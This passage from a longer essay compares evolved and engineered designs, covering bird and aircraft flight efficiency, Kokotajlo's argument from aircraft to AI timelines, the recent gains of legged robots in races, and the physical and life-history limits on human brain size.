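For the Zephyr, we can count one full charge for each of the 64 nights, which reduces the score to 111.7 / 64 = 1.7. The aircraft also flies by day on electricity directly from its solar cells. If it uses as much by day as by night, the score halves to about 0.9. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the battery may not empty every night and some of the electricity runs the instruments.

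Electricity is also a more refined form of energy than food or jet fuel. If we count the sunlight that reaches the solar cells instead of the electricity they produce, and assume the cells are 30% efficient, the Zephyr's score is about 0.3.

| Flier | AI Impacts' score (kg·m/J) | Corrected score (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross, in still air | 2.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
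| Zephyr, counting all its electricity | 111.7 | about 0.9 |
| Zephyr, counting sunlight | 111.7 | about 0.3 |

The best birds and the best aircraft are about equally efficient at moving weight through the air, within a factor of two or three, so neither is clearly better. The remaining differences depend on what we count as fuel.

The figure of 2.2 is the right one for working out how much fish an albatross needs for its journey. One could object that a correction for the wind is unfair, because living off the wind is what the bird is good at. But counting only food or fuel would give the Zephyr an unlimited score, because it needs no fuel after take-off. The 111.7 would have doubled if the same aircraft had stayed up for twice as long.

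In 2020, AI Impacts noticed that scores for mass times distance per energy fell within a fairly narrow band, and suspected that this band was "natural for some reason". The band is narrow because the score depends on only two numbers in the formula, and neither evolution nor engineers have improved them very much. MacKay thought that airliners had little left to gain. Of the two proposed improvements he cited, a new body shape would cut the energy needed by only 9%, and smoothing the airflow over the wings would cut it by only 7.5%. Gliders have much higher lift-to-drag ratios, but they can't carry useful loads.

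Aircraft were faster than birds and could carry people decades before they matched birds in efficiency. The Wright Flyer, at 0.042, was 10 to 16 times less efficient than an albatross in still air. The C21 Project gives lift-to-drag ratios of about 8 for a flying boat of around 1920, 14 for an airliner of around 1935 and 20 for one of around 1985.

### Why a butterfly goes farther on a joule

The butterfly flies so much farther per unit of energy almost entirely because it is lighter. The energy needed per metre is *mg* / ((*L*/*D*) × *η*), so if two fliers are equally well designed, one that weighs half as much goes twice as far on the same energy.

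A monarch weighs about 0.6 grams, and a half-loaded 747 is about 480 million times as heavy. The butterfly travels only about 170 million times as far per unit of energy, so per kilogram it is just over a third as efficient as the 747, even with the wind's help. Small fliers tend to have poor lift-to-drag ratios.

A machine that weighed as much as a monarch and had a tenth of the 747's efficiency per kilogram would fly about 100,000 metres on a kilojoule, which matches AI Impacts' low estimate for the butterfly. The missing data on small drones therefore matter. After the correction, the Zephyr's 1,490 m/kJ falls to about 12. That makes the model aircraft the best machine on this measure again and returns the butterfly's lead to a factor of several thousand.

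Neither of AI Impacts' measures is based on cargo alone. Cargo makes up about a third of a full 747 freighter's weight, so the plane scores about 0.2 kg·m/J when only the cargo is counted. A butterfly carries no cargo, so the 747 is better for transporting goods.

Size makes little difference to how far a bird or aircraft can fly without refuelling, because a heavier one needs more fuel but can also carry more. MacKay calculated a range of about 13,000 km for any bird or aircraft that starts with nearly half its weight as fuel. The longest flights he cited were 16,560 km for a 747 and 11,000 km for a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs about a kilogram. Engineers can exceed that range if they sacrifice nearly everything else, as with the GlobalFlyer, which was 83% fuel at take-off and flew 41,467 km with one man on board.

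### Kokotajlo's argument from planes to AI

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared birds with aircraft to argue that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence about whether powerful AI is far away. He was answering people who think these features mean it must be. Most people who make the comparison want to show that machines can beat evolved designs.

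He imagined a debate in the late 1800s. An optimist says that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people can build winged machines that do the same once engines are light and strong enough. A sceptic replies that birds flap, sense tiny eddies in the air and regrow their feathers, that nobody knows how they soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. The sceptic's claims are all roughly true, yet aircraft flew soon afterwards. They did not flap, soar or take off from rough ground, and they used far more energy than birds do.

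Kokotajlo cited AI Impacts' table to support his point about energy. The correction weakens that point for modern airliners, which are about as efficient as birds. The point still holds for the Wright Flyer, and his argument requires only that the first machines were inefficient.

The central claim is that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even when a crude and powerful one would do the job. Suppose that a simple artificial network ten times the size of a human brain could think as well as a person. Kokotajlo gave five reasons why the brain would look just as it does now:

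- Evolved things are generally hard for people to understand, even when a simpler design would work.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow the body down and make birth harder, so evolution would favour clever ways to save space.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more experience to learn from, but also more time to be eaten, so evolution would build in instincts.
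- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so refinements cost it nothing extra.
- An animal with a powerful but blank mind might not pursue survival and offspring, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right goals.

An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose evolution would produce a complicated brain with 99% probability if a crude network were enough for human-level thought, and with 100% probability if it were not. Finding that the brain is complicated then multiplies the odds that a crude network is enough by 0.99, which hardly changes them.

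The reasoning is sound, but two of the five reasons depend on the crude design being larger or needing more training than a brain. The brain's complexity would count more heavily against a claim that a simple network no bigger than the brain could do as well, because evolution would then have had less need for the complicated version. Kokotajlo also granted that there is a better version of the sceptic's argument, which would name a particular feature of the brain and show both that powerful AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks. He thought the brain's ability to learn from little data was one of the better candidates.

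Both Kokotajlo's argument and the argument from evolution's limits favour machines, but only the second requires the brain to be a mediocre design. Kokotajlo's works even if the brain is excellent, as long as engineers can supply the resources for a wasteful substitute. Flight fits his argument better. The albatross's shape is as good as an airliner's, so there is little sign that evolution was stuck at a poor local optimum. The 747 is faster and carries more because it burns fuel at about 120 megawatts, over two million times the albatross's 50 watts. No animal could grow or feed its engines, whose efficiency depends on how much heat their materials can stand.

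### Engine power and the date of the first flight

Kokotajlo also made the stronger claim that engine power determined when the first aircraft flew. He guessed that people would have learned to fly soon after their engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines and found that the engines improved steadily. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, around when engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

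The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, many of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive, and the value for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thought that none of this would change the overall picture, and an error of a factor of two probably wouldn't.

He argued that more engine power increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one. Some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would still fail with an engine a hundred times stronger. He expected the same of AI, with network size and training length in place of engine power. On this view, the milestone to watch is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

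Two other aircraft show that a good enough engine was neither sufficient for flight nor strictly necessary. Samuel Langley's crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' first flight, although its engine had nearly four times as much power for its weight as theirs. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, although by Kokotajlo's own estimate human muscle at its best has about a tenth of the power per kilogram of bird muscle. Modern materials and seven decades of aerodynamics had reduced the power needed to fly.

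Neither example refutes Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, since Langley was only one inventor and the Gossamer Albatross came much later. But the examples make it harder to apply the lesson to AI, because a forecaster who knows how large a network is must still judge how much insight its builders have.

### Is flight a typical case?

Readers of the post asked whether other inventions would support the opposite conclusion. One suggested nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Engineers have worked on fusion since the 1950s and it still doesn't supply electricity to homes, though an optimist could have argued long ago that only temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas mattered, and that stronger magnets would solve the remaining problems. Flight may come to mind as a precedent because it is one of the attempts that succeeded. Kokotajlo had called his evidence weak for a similar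 reason, and wanted someone to study many cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had.

Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This may mean intelligence is the harder problem. However, some things that are hard to evolve are easy to engineer. No large animal has wheels, but people have made them for more than five thousand years.

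A third objection was that engineers have to know what they are looking for. It is harder to tell whether a machine is intelligent than whether it has left the ground. The same difficulty affects the choice of the key quantity. Comparing the power per kilogram of bird muscles and engines makes sense because they do the same job, but Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure the "size" and "training time" of a brain, and a long exchange beneath the post did not settle the question.

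To show how easy flight becomes with very powerful engines, Kokotajlo sketched a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip. He thought it would be stable because its centre of gravity was low. A reader replied that this belief is a common mistake, known as the pendulum rocket fallacy, and that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft. Kokotajlo admitted the error but kept his conclusion. He later wrote that the episode had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI developers are missing important insights. Small drones now fly with several rotors and simple frames, much as he imagined, but sensors and a computer have to correct their balance many times a second.

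## Running animals and running robots

Aircraft don't flap, perch or hunt, so they avoid much of what makes a bird's life difficult. Legged robots face nearly the same task as running animals, and until recently animals did it much better. In 2026, two-legged robots beat human records at distances from 100 metres to the half marathon.

### Why animals were ahead in 2024

In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared running animals with running robots, counting any movement on legs as running. They found that animals were ahead on all three of their measures, which were range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner can travel on its own. Agility covers speed, jumping, turning and recovering from a push. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or the ground changes.

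Ranger, the robot with the longest range, walked 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. Its cost of transport, the energy needed to move a unit of weight over a unit of distance, was half that of a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it. The average person has enough fat to keep walking long after Ranger's batteries run out. Exceptional athletes, who eat on the way, can run hundreds of kilometres over several days.

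On even ground, the fastest legged robots approached the speed of animals their own size, but they fell further behind on uneven or soft ground. They also lost most of their range and agility when they carried a heavy load or had a damaged leg. By contrast, a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects shed a limb to distract a predator and keep going.

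### Better parts in a worse runner

Burden and colleagues then divided each runner into five subsystems and compared figures for the best biological and engineered versions already in use in running animals and robots. The table shows their main results for runners heavier than a kilogram.

| Subsystem | Where engineered parts lead | Where animals lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a fuel tank refills about ten times as fast as an animal can digest | Fat provides about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery |
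| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density, and about ten times as strong | The fine structure of bone stops cracks from spreading |
| Actuation (muscles and motors) | Motors can be over 90% efficient, against about 30% for muscle, and have at least ten times the peak power per kilogram | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much turning force per kilogram as a motor without gears |
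| Sensing | Strain gauges detect much smaller deformations | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, while robots have a handful of sensors |
| Control | Network cables carry signals with at least 1,000 times less delay than nerves | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of the same type |

The animals' lead in stored energy shrinks because muscle converts energy into movement less efficiently than a motor does. If muscle converts 30% and a motor converts 90%, a kilogram of fat provides about 17 times as much movement as a kilogram of battery, rather than 50 times. Gears can also close the gap in turning force. Biological parts compare better at the size of an insect, where motors and batteries work poorly.

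Burden and colleagues accepted that fat, muscle, plentiful sensors and large brains explain some of the animals' lead, but argued that these don't explain most of it. They imagined a cyborg with the best biological and engineered parts: fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre frame, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous network of neurons. They suspected that roboticists still couldn't make it run like an animal. Even in a simulation where nothing broke and the controller had perfect information, they expected it to be less agile and robust than an animal. They concluded by elimination that biology's advantage lies mainly in integration, meaning how well the parts work together.

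The conclusion depends heavily on that guess, since nobody has built the cyborg or run the simulation. The review does explain why integration would be hard, by naming four obstacles:

- Engineers have few good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't improve them systematically.
- Parts impose trade-offs on each other. A bigger battery holds more energy, for example, but the legs have to carry it.
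- Combined parts can behave in ways that none of them does alone, for better or worse. Burden and colleagues call this emergence, and engineers only discover it by putting the parts together.
- There are far too many combinations to try. Twenty design choices with ten options each would already give 10^20 different robots.

Burden and colleagues found that animals are strongest in how well their many parts work together, which fits awkwardly with the usual account of evolution's limits. Yudkowsky argued that selection is slow to build mechanisms with many interdependent parts, and step 4 of the argument from those limits treats changing many parts at once as a designer's strength. The finding and Yudkowsky's claim can both be true. Selection may take a very long time to assemble such a mechanism, but it tests only whole animals, so over millions of generations it adjusts every part to the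 others. Roboticists, by contrast, mostly use motors and batteries that industry developed because it could mass-produce them efficiently, whether or not they suit a running leg.

### From falling over to breaking records

Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Robots regularly fell over, and at least one took its operator down with it, according to Smithsonian magazine. The winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

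At the next race, in April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Another Honor robot was faster, at 48:19, but a human operator steered it, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 (*Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). That raised 48:19 to about 57:59, so Lightning, which steered itself, won.

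Sprinting improved almost as much. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, the winner of the 100 metres took 21.50 seconds (New Scientist, *On your marks, get set, fall!*, 2025). A year later, Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran the distance in 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, then 8.64, within five days. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) gives the 2025 time for 400 metres, and *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 time.

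| Distance | Robot in 2025 | Robot in 2026 | Human record | Robots' gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 2.5 times |
| 400 metres | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 2.3 times |
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 3.2 times |

Tiangong Ultra beat Usain Bolt's time but ran differently. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) reports that the robot starts upright, without blocks, and that in its first record run it stood still for almost a second after the signal. One sports scientist estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark nearly two seconds earlier. The robot took more than 50 steps to Bolt's 41, at roughly six a second compared with his four. It also held its top speed to the end, while even the best human sprinters slow down over the last 20 metres because their muscles tire.

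### Prepared courses and a padded wall

The half-marathon robots ran on their own course, which they had rehearsed. Support crews followed them and swapped empty batteries, sometimes in under ten seconds. Only 38% of the entries steered themselves, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The course was harder than a running track, with slopes of up to 8%, nearly right-angled turns and 100 metres of climbing. But the robots had a map of it in advance, and Lightning still crashed into a barricade, fell and stayed down until its handlers set it upright.

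Tiangong Ultra couldn't stop after its sprints. After the 8.64-second final, it and several other robots crashed into a padded barrier, as OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports. Elsewhere at the Games, robots collapsed at the starting signal or failed on the obstacle course. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), the chief technology officer of the centre that built the champion gives today's humanoids 60 points out of 100. One robot showed real robustness in the 400 metres when it tripped over a fallen rival, regained its balance within seconds and still finished in 38.15 seconds.

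People are slow for animals of their size, so a robot that outruns them may still be slower than other animals that size. The highest humanoid speed reported in Fortune (2026) is 14.5 metres per second, which Honor said its robot reached in a trial. An ostrich, which also runs on two legs, can reach about 19 metres per second, and a cheetah, which weighs no more than many people, can reach more than 25. Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots at every size, and these races do not contradict that.

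Legs are also least useful on a flat track, because wheels are faster there. The main reason to give a machine legs is to cross ground that wheels can't, such as rubble, stairs or deep snow, and the record-breaking runs included none of these.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the half marathon a publicity stunt and compared it to racing horses against cars. Jonathan Hurst, who helped create the two-legged robot Cassie, thought the critics were asking a lot, as if someone had complained that the first cars couldn't fly. Brooks is right that we can infer a lot about a person's balance, perception and resilience when they finish such a race, and much less from a robot's time. But speed was part of what Burden and colleagues meant by agility, and robots became much faster.

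### Was integration the problem?

Robots seem to have improved quickly largely because engineers found better ways to combine good existing parts, without any major invention. Alan Fern, who helped build the robot Cassie, saw no scientific advance in how the 2026 robots ran and credited engineering and investment. Those robots probably learned to run through trial and error in simulation, as Cassie did before its outdoor 5 km run in 2021.

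Another robot from the Games, Tien Kung Omni, shows how this training can deal with trade-offs between parts. Its engineers planned for it to swing its arms like a human sprinter, but blind search during simulated training led it to run with its hands held up near its face, and it won a 400-metre final that way. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), one of the engineers explains that fast arm swings heat the shoulder joints and use too much energy for the robot to last the distance. Simulation also reduces the problem of too many combinations, because each trial takes so few resources.

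The best evidence that integration matters comes from RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korean university KAIST that wasn't designed to break a speed record. It ran a full marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds, slightly faster than the average human runner. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that its designers first worked out where walking robots waste energy. About two thirds of it turned into heat in the motors and their electronics.

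That is far from the 90% efficiency in the table. A motor is that efficient only at a suitable speed and load, and a leg motor often has to hold up weight while barely turning. Comparing motors with muscles in isolation therefore overstated how good the motors were for running.

The KAIST team lightened the legs and used the weight they saved for a bigger battery. They also built motor electronics with lower resistance, chose motors that needed less current for the same force, and trained the robot to put its feet down softly. RAIBO2 goes about three times as far on a charge as other four-legged robots, with a projected range of around 64 km. It uses less energy per kilogram per metre than the average human runner, although electricity is a more refined fuel than food. A person had to steer it because it had no software to interpret what its camera recorded.

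Cooling fits the 2024 diagnosis less well, because at least one of the parts wasn't good enough for an hour of running. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that motors were already good enough for short runs but overheated on long ones. Honor solved this with a liquid-cooling system adapted from its phones. In some of the half-marathon robots, liquid cooling lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80 °C to around 60 °C. Burden and colleagues mentioned that heat limits what motors can sustain, but the large advantage they reported for motors over muscle was in peak power.

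Ding now thinks hardware no longer limits these robots and the remaining work is on the algorithms. This matches the review on agility and robustness, and the failures on the obstacle course suggest the same. An engineer at the robot maker Unitree said getting past obstacles requires perception, decision-making, motion control and reliable hardware to work together.

The pattern of progress also fits the first obstacle in the review, the lack of measures. Robots improved fastest where teams could compete to lower a single number, such as a race time. Nobody has an equally simple score for crossing unfamiliar ground safely. If AI developers face the same difficulty, we should expect AI to overtake people first on tasks with a clear score, which would help explain why current models are so much better at some tasks than others.

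### Ten centimetres of leg

The robot Lightning's legs were 95 cm long in April 2026. By the August Games they were 105 cm, according to a China Central Television report that DW cites. Animals would need many generations to evolve legs a tenth longer, and every generation would have to walk, feed and breed with the legs it had. Engineers can take a robot apart to change its legs, and it doesn't have to work again until they finish.

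Evolution can also produce longer legs, as it did in the ancestors of horses. A slightly longer leg probably makes an animal slightly faster, so there may be no fitness valley to cross. Honor's redesign is therefore good evidence that designers work faster than selection, but not that selection leaves animals stuck with legs that are too short. Selection has also produced a leg similar to those of the fastest robots, which Ding describes as having large motors at the hip and knee and very light shins and feet, because a runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground. Horses and ostriches likewise have most of their leg muscle high on the leg.

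The cooling system is a better example of something evolution can't do. Burden and colleagues point out that an improvement in how cockroaches run doesn't help cheetahs, because animals on separate branches of the evolutionary tree generally can't share their innovations. Engineers can copy from any other robot, or from a phone. Many copies of a robot can also practise at once, in simulation or in the real world, and share the data directly. By the review's estimate, animals have had between a thousand and ten million times as many generations as robots, but robots have advanced much faster.

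In April 2024, Burden and colleagues correctly described what legged robots couldn't do and had a good idea of why. They were optimistic that robots would outrun animals "someday", but gave little hint of how soon robots would overcome some of those limits. Almost exactly two years later, a robot beat the human half-marathon record.

Extrapolating from the year after the first race would be just as risky. The robots started from a very low level, and the number of teams in the half marathon grew from about 20 to more than 100, which can't happen every year. Another 2.5-fold gain over 100 metres would mean a time of about 3.5 seconds, or an average of 29 metres per second, which is roughly a cheetah's top speed.

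## The human brain: what has limited its evolution

Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners leave more descendants, whether or not those brains were more intelligent. The human brain could therefore be close to a peak of fitness and still be far from the greatest intelligence that nerve tissue allows.

About 2.5 million years ago, our ancestors had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. Over the roughly 100,000 generations since, brain volume has tripled to about 1,350 cubic centimetres (cm³). Biologists have proposed several limits on further growth. Some are physical and would apply to any brain made of nerve cells. Others come from human life history, the schedule on which people are born, grow up and have children, and would not affect an intelligent system that does not have to be born.

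### Energy and heat

An adult human brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is 20 to 25% of the body's resting energy use, though the brain makes up only 2% of body weight. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share at about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3 to 4% for most mammals. In human children, it is about 87% at birth and 44% at age five.

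Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) found that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. On this account, the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has about 86 billion neurons. Doubling that number would require another 400 kilocalories a day, so people would need to find about a fifth more food.

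The rule describes averages across species, and it fails within a single brain. *From fossils to mind* (2023) reports that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only 10% of its energy. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of our thinking, holds about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. A neuron in the cortex therefore uses about 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, so how much energy a bigger brain needs depends on which part grows.

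Diet seems to have set this limit in practice. Dunbar (2026) found in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* that primates evolved significantly larger brains only if they came to eat more fruit. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects many writers' view that cooking supplied the extra energy for human brains. Most people now have 400 kilocalories to spare, so this is an example of what Bostrom and Sandberg called changed trade-offs.

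Heat physically limits the size of the brain, but apparently only well above its present size. Blood carries heat out of the brain, so cooling doesn't depend on the surface of the head, and a larger brain could receive more blood. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites a 1995 model by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick in which heat and energy supply alone would not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size.

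### The birth canal

MIRI names the width of the birth canal as a limit on human brains. Walking on two legs favours a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to babies with large heads requires a wide one. The idea dates from the early twentieth century, and the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named it the "obstetrical dilemma" in the 1960s.

The largest test so far supports the conflict but suggests that its cause is more complicated. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 people and compared the results with their genes and medical records. Women with narrower birth canals had more obstructed labours and emergency caesareans. People with wider canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis, but less back pain. They also had more incontinence and prolapse, in which organs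 slip down because the muscles beneath them can't hold them up.

Researchers still disagree about which of these costs kept the canal narrow. Several authors rejected the whole dilemma because some experiments found no link between hip width and the energy people use in walking. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) replied that the studies were small and that reanalysing two of them gave a weak link. Two newer studies point to other costs. *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (University of Vienna, 2026) reports that wider hips barely change the total energy of walking but put a heavy strain on certain hip muscles. Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed two Neanderthal pelvises and found that they closely resembled ours in the parts that matter for birth, but not in those that matter for walking. They concluded that birth conflicts with support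 for the organs rather than with walking (IBS Center for Climate Physics, *Rethinking birth and bipedalism*).

Human birth can be dangerous even if natural selection has optimised the width of the pelvis. In a model by Grunstra and colleagues, each extra millimetre of width slightly raises the risk of prolapse, but a canal too narrow for the baby is disastrous. Women's pelvises vary, so an average wide enough for every birth would raise nearly every woman's risk of prolapse, even though few needed the extra width. The average that leaves the most surviving children is a little narrower, so some babies do not fit through the canal.

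In squirrel monkeys and bush babies, the fit at birth is about as tight as in humans or tighter, according to Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026). These animals have small brains and don't walk upright as we do, so a difficult birth is poor evidence that a species' brain has grown as large as it can.

The birth canal also limits the newborn's brain more than the adult's. *Take it to the limit* (2023) reports that a human baby's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. The baby's brain is about 380 cm³ and then grows 3.6-fold. If it grew fivefold instead, the adult brain would reach 1,900 cm³ without the baby needing a larger head at birth. Hofman likewise thinks birth is unlikely to be what limits the adult brain. However, the extra growth would have to happen during childhood, which has its own disadvantages.

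### Wiring and signal delay

Every brain also has to connect its parts. Nerve cells send signals along fibres called axons. Short axons run mainly through the grey matter, where the cells are, and long ones make up most of the white matter beneath it. If each of *U* processing units had its own fibre to every other unit, the brain would need *U*(*U* − 1) fibres, so doubling the number of units would roughly quadruple the number of fibres.

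Distance makes this worse. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, its long fibres become 26% longer (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Signal speed in an insulated fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's width, so the fibres must also be 26% wider for signals to arrive as quickly as before. Each fibre then takes up twice the space (1.26³ = 2), and if there are also twice as many fibres, the volume of white matter quadruples.

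By the scaling rule that Hofman fitted to monkeys, apes and people, doubling the brain multiplies white matter by only about 2.4, while grey matter doubles. Bigger brains limit their wiring by linking each neuron directly to a smaller share of the others and by doing more of their work locally. In people, each unit of cortex connects to about a thousand others, and a message between any two takes about two steps. The fastest fibres carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, which is slow compared with a signal in a copper wire.

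Hofman argues that these economies eventually fail. In a brain of 3,000 cm³, about half the volume would be white matter, compared with a third in ours. The space left for everything outside the cortex would peak at about 3,500 cm³ and then shrink, and at about 8,750 cm³ the cortex and its wiring would fill the whole skull. He takes processing power to peak at 3,500 cm³ too, and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of that maximum power. A brain 2.5 times the size of ours would therefore be only 1.5 times as capable. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick put the human brain's performance 20 to 30% below the best possible, which they expected at about twice our brain volume. On their figures, the best brain of this type would outperform ours by 25 to 43%.

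If either model is right, brain size gives little support to step 2 of the argument from evolution's limits. The human brain would be fairly close to the best version of its design, and a much better thinker would need a different layout or material.

Both models are speculative, though. Hofman measures processing power by the volume of the parts of the brain outside the cortex, and nobody has shown that this volume predicts intelligence. His rule comes from primates with brains no larger than ours, and he extends it to more than twice that size. Elephants and sperm whales already have brains heavier than the size he considers best, although brains in other orders of mammals follow different rules. Hofman also grants that evolution might produce new structures.

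A stronger reason to think brains are well laid out is that simple principles predict much of their anatomy. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) showed that separating the two tissues shortens signal delays in a highly connected network. But evolution doesn't minimise any one quantity. According to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (2012), researchers once claimed that the shortest possible wiring fully explained the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but better data proved them wrong. The worm has more wire than the minimum, perhaps because some signals have to arrive quickly.

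### Childhood, attention and memory

A brain that takes longer to grow and learn delays reproduction. Suppose 3% of children die each year, as might happen among people without medicine. If childhood lasted five more years, 14% of those who would otherwise have reached adulthood would die first (1 − 0.97⁵), and parents would have to provide more food. The benefits of a larger brain would have to make up for both. Hofman links the tripling of human brain size to a presumed doubling of lifespan, which would have given adults more time to make up for a longer childhood.

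Some abilities also trade off against each other. Attention is an example, because any thinker with limited time has to decide when to stop. Say that someone picks berries from a bush and after *t* minutes has gathered a fraction 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*) of them, and that the next bush is five minutes' walk away. The average yield per minute is

(1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5),

which is highest if the picker leaves after about 2.9 minutes. Leaving after one minute lowers the yield by 28%, and staying for ten lowers it by 36%. More persistence helps a distractible picker and hurts a stubborn one.

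Drugs that improve concentration seem to work in a similar way. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and alert, improved test performance only in people with lower IQs. Memory may also have a best level. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory had no limit that Luria could find, but who struggled to recognise faces because he noticed every change of expression. A single case is weak evidence, and Shereshevskii may have had other unusual traits.

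A machine would face the berry picker's problem too, but it could run a copy at every bush. Most of the other limits depend on bodies:

| Limit | Kind of limit | How tightly it seems to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Diet and life history | Tightly for our ancestors, loosely where food is plentiful |
| Heat | Physical | Not until about ten times the present size |
| Birth canal | Life history | Tightly for newborns, loosely for adults |
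| Long childhood | Life history | Probably tightly before modern medicine |
| Wiring and signal delay | Physical, for nerve tissue | Two models put the best size at 2 to 2.5 times ours |
| Dividing attention | Applies to any thinker with limited time | Depends on the task |

### Crows and parrots

Birds also reached high intelligence, with a different kind of brain from that of mammals. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 420, yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found ravens comparable to great apes in tests of both kinds of skill.

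Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) helped explain how by dissolving bird brains into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. As *Bird brains* summarises, parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. The birds' neurons are smaller and closer together, which should also shorten the delays between them.

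Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to our cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. The regions of the bird pallium form dense clusters rather than the six layers of the mammalian cortex, although the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) on animal intelligence describes signs of layers and columns in its sensory areas.

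So nerve tissue can be packed much more tightly than in any primate, and the mammalian layout isn't the only one that supports complex thought. This is probably the best evidence that the human brain is at a local peak. Mammals would have had to change the size of their neurons and the way the forebrain develops, and the intermediate versions may have worked badly. Another explanation is that mammals were under less pressure to save weight, because walking animals, unlike flying ones, don't need light brains.

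We don't know whether the bird layout would work at human size. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* claims that birds lack the type of neuron that sends long fibres across the mammalian cortex, and may need more neurons to do the same computation. Long connections matter much more in a 1,350-gram human brain than in a 15-gram bird brain. Dense packing also saves no energy unless each small neuron uses less. At the mammalian rate of energy use per neuron, a human brain with twice as many neurons would need 40 watts, however small the neurons were.

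### What human genes suggest

Differences between people are another reason to think human intelligence has room to improve. Thousands of genetic variants affect scores on intelligence tests, each by a tiny amount, and nobody has all the helpful ones. Someone who did might be far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

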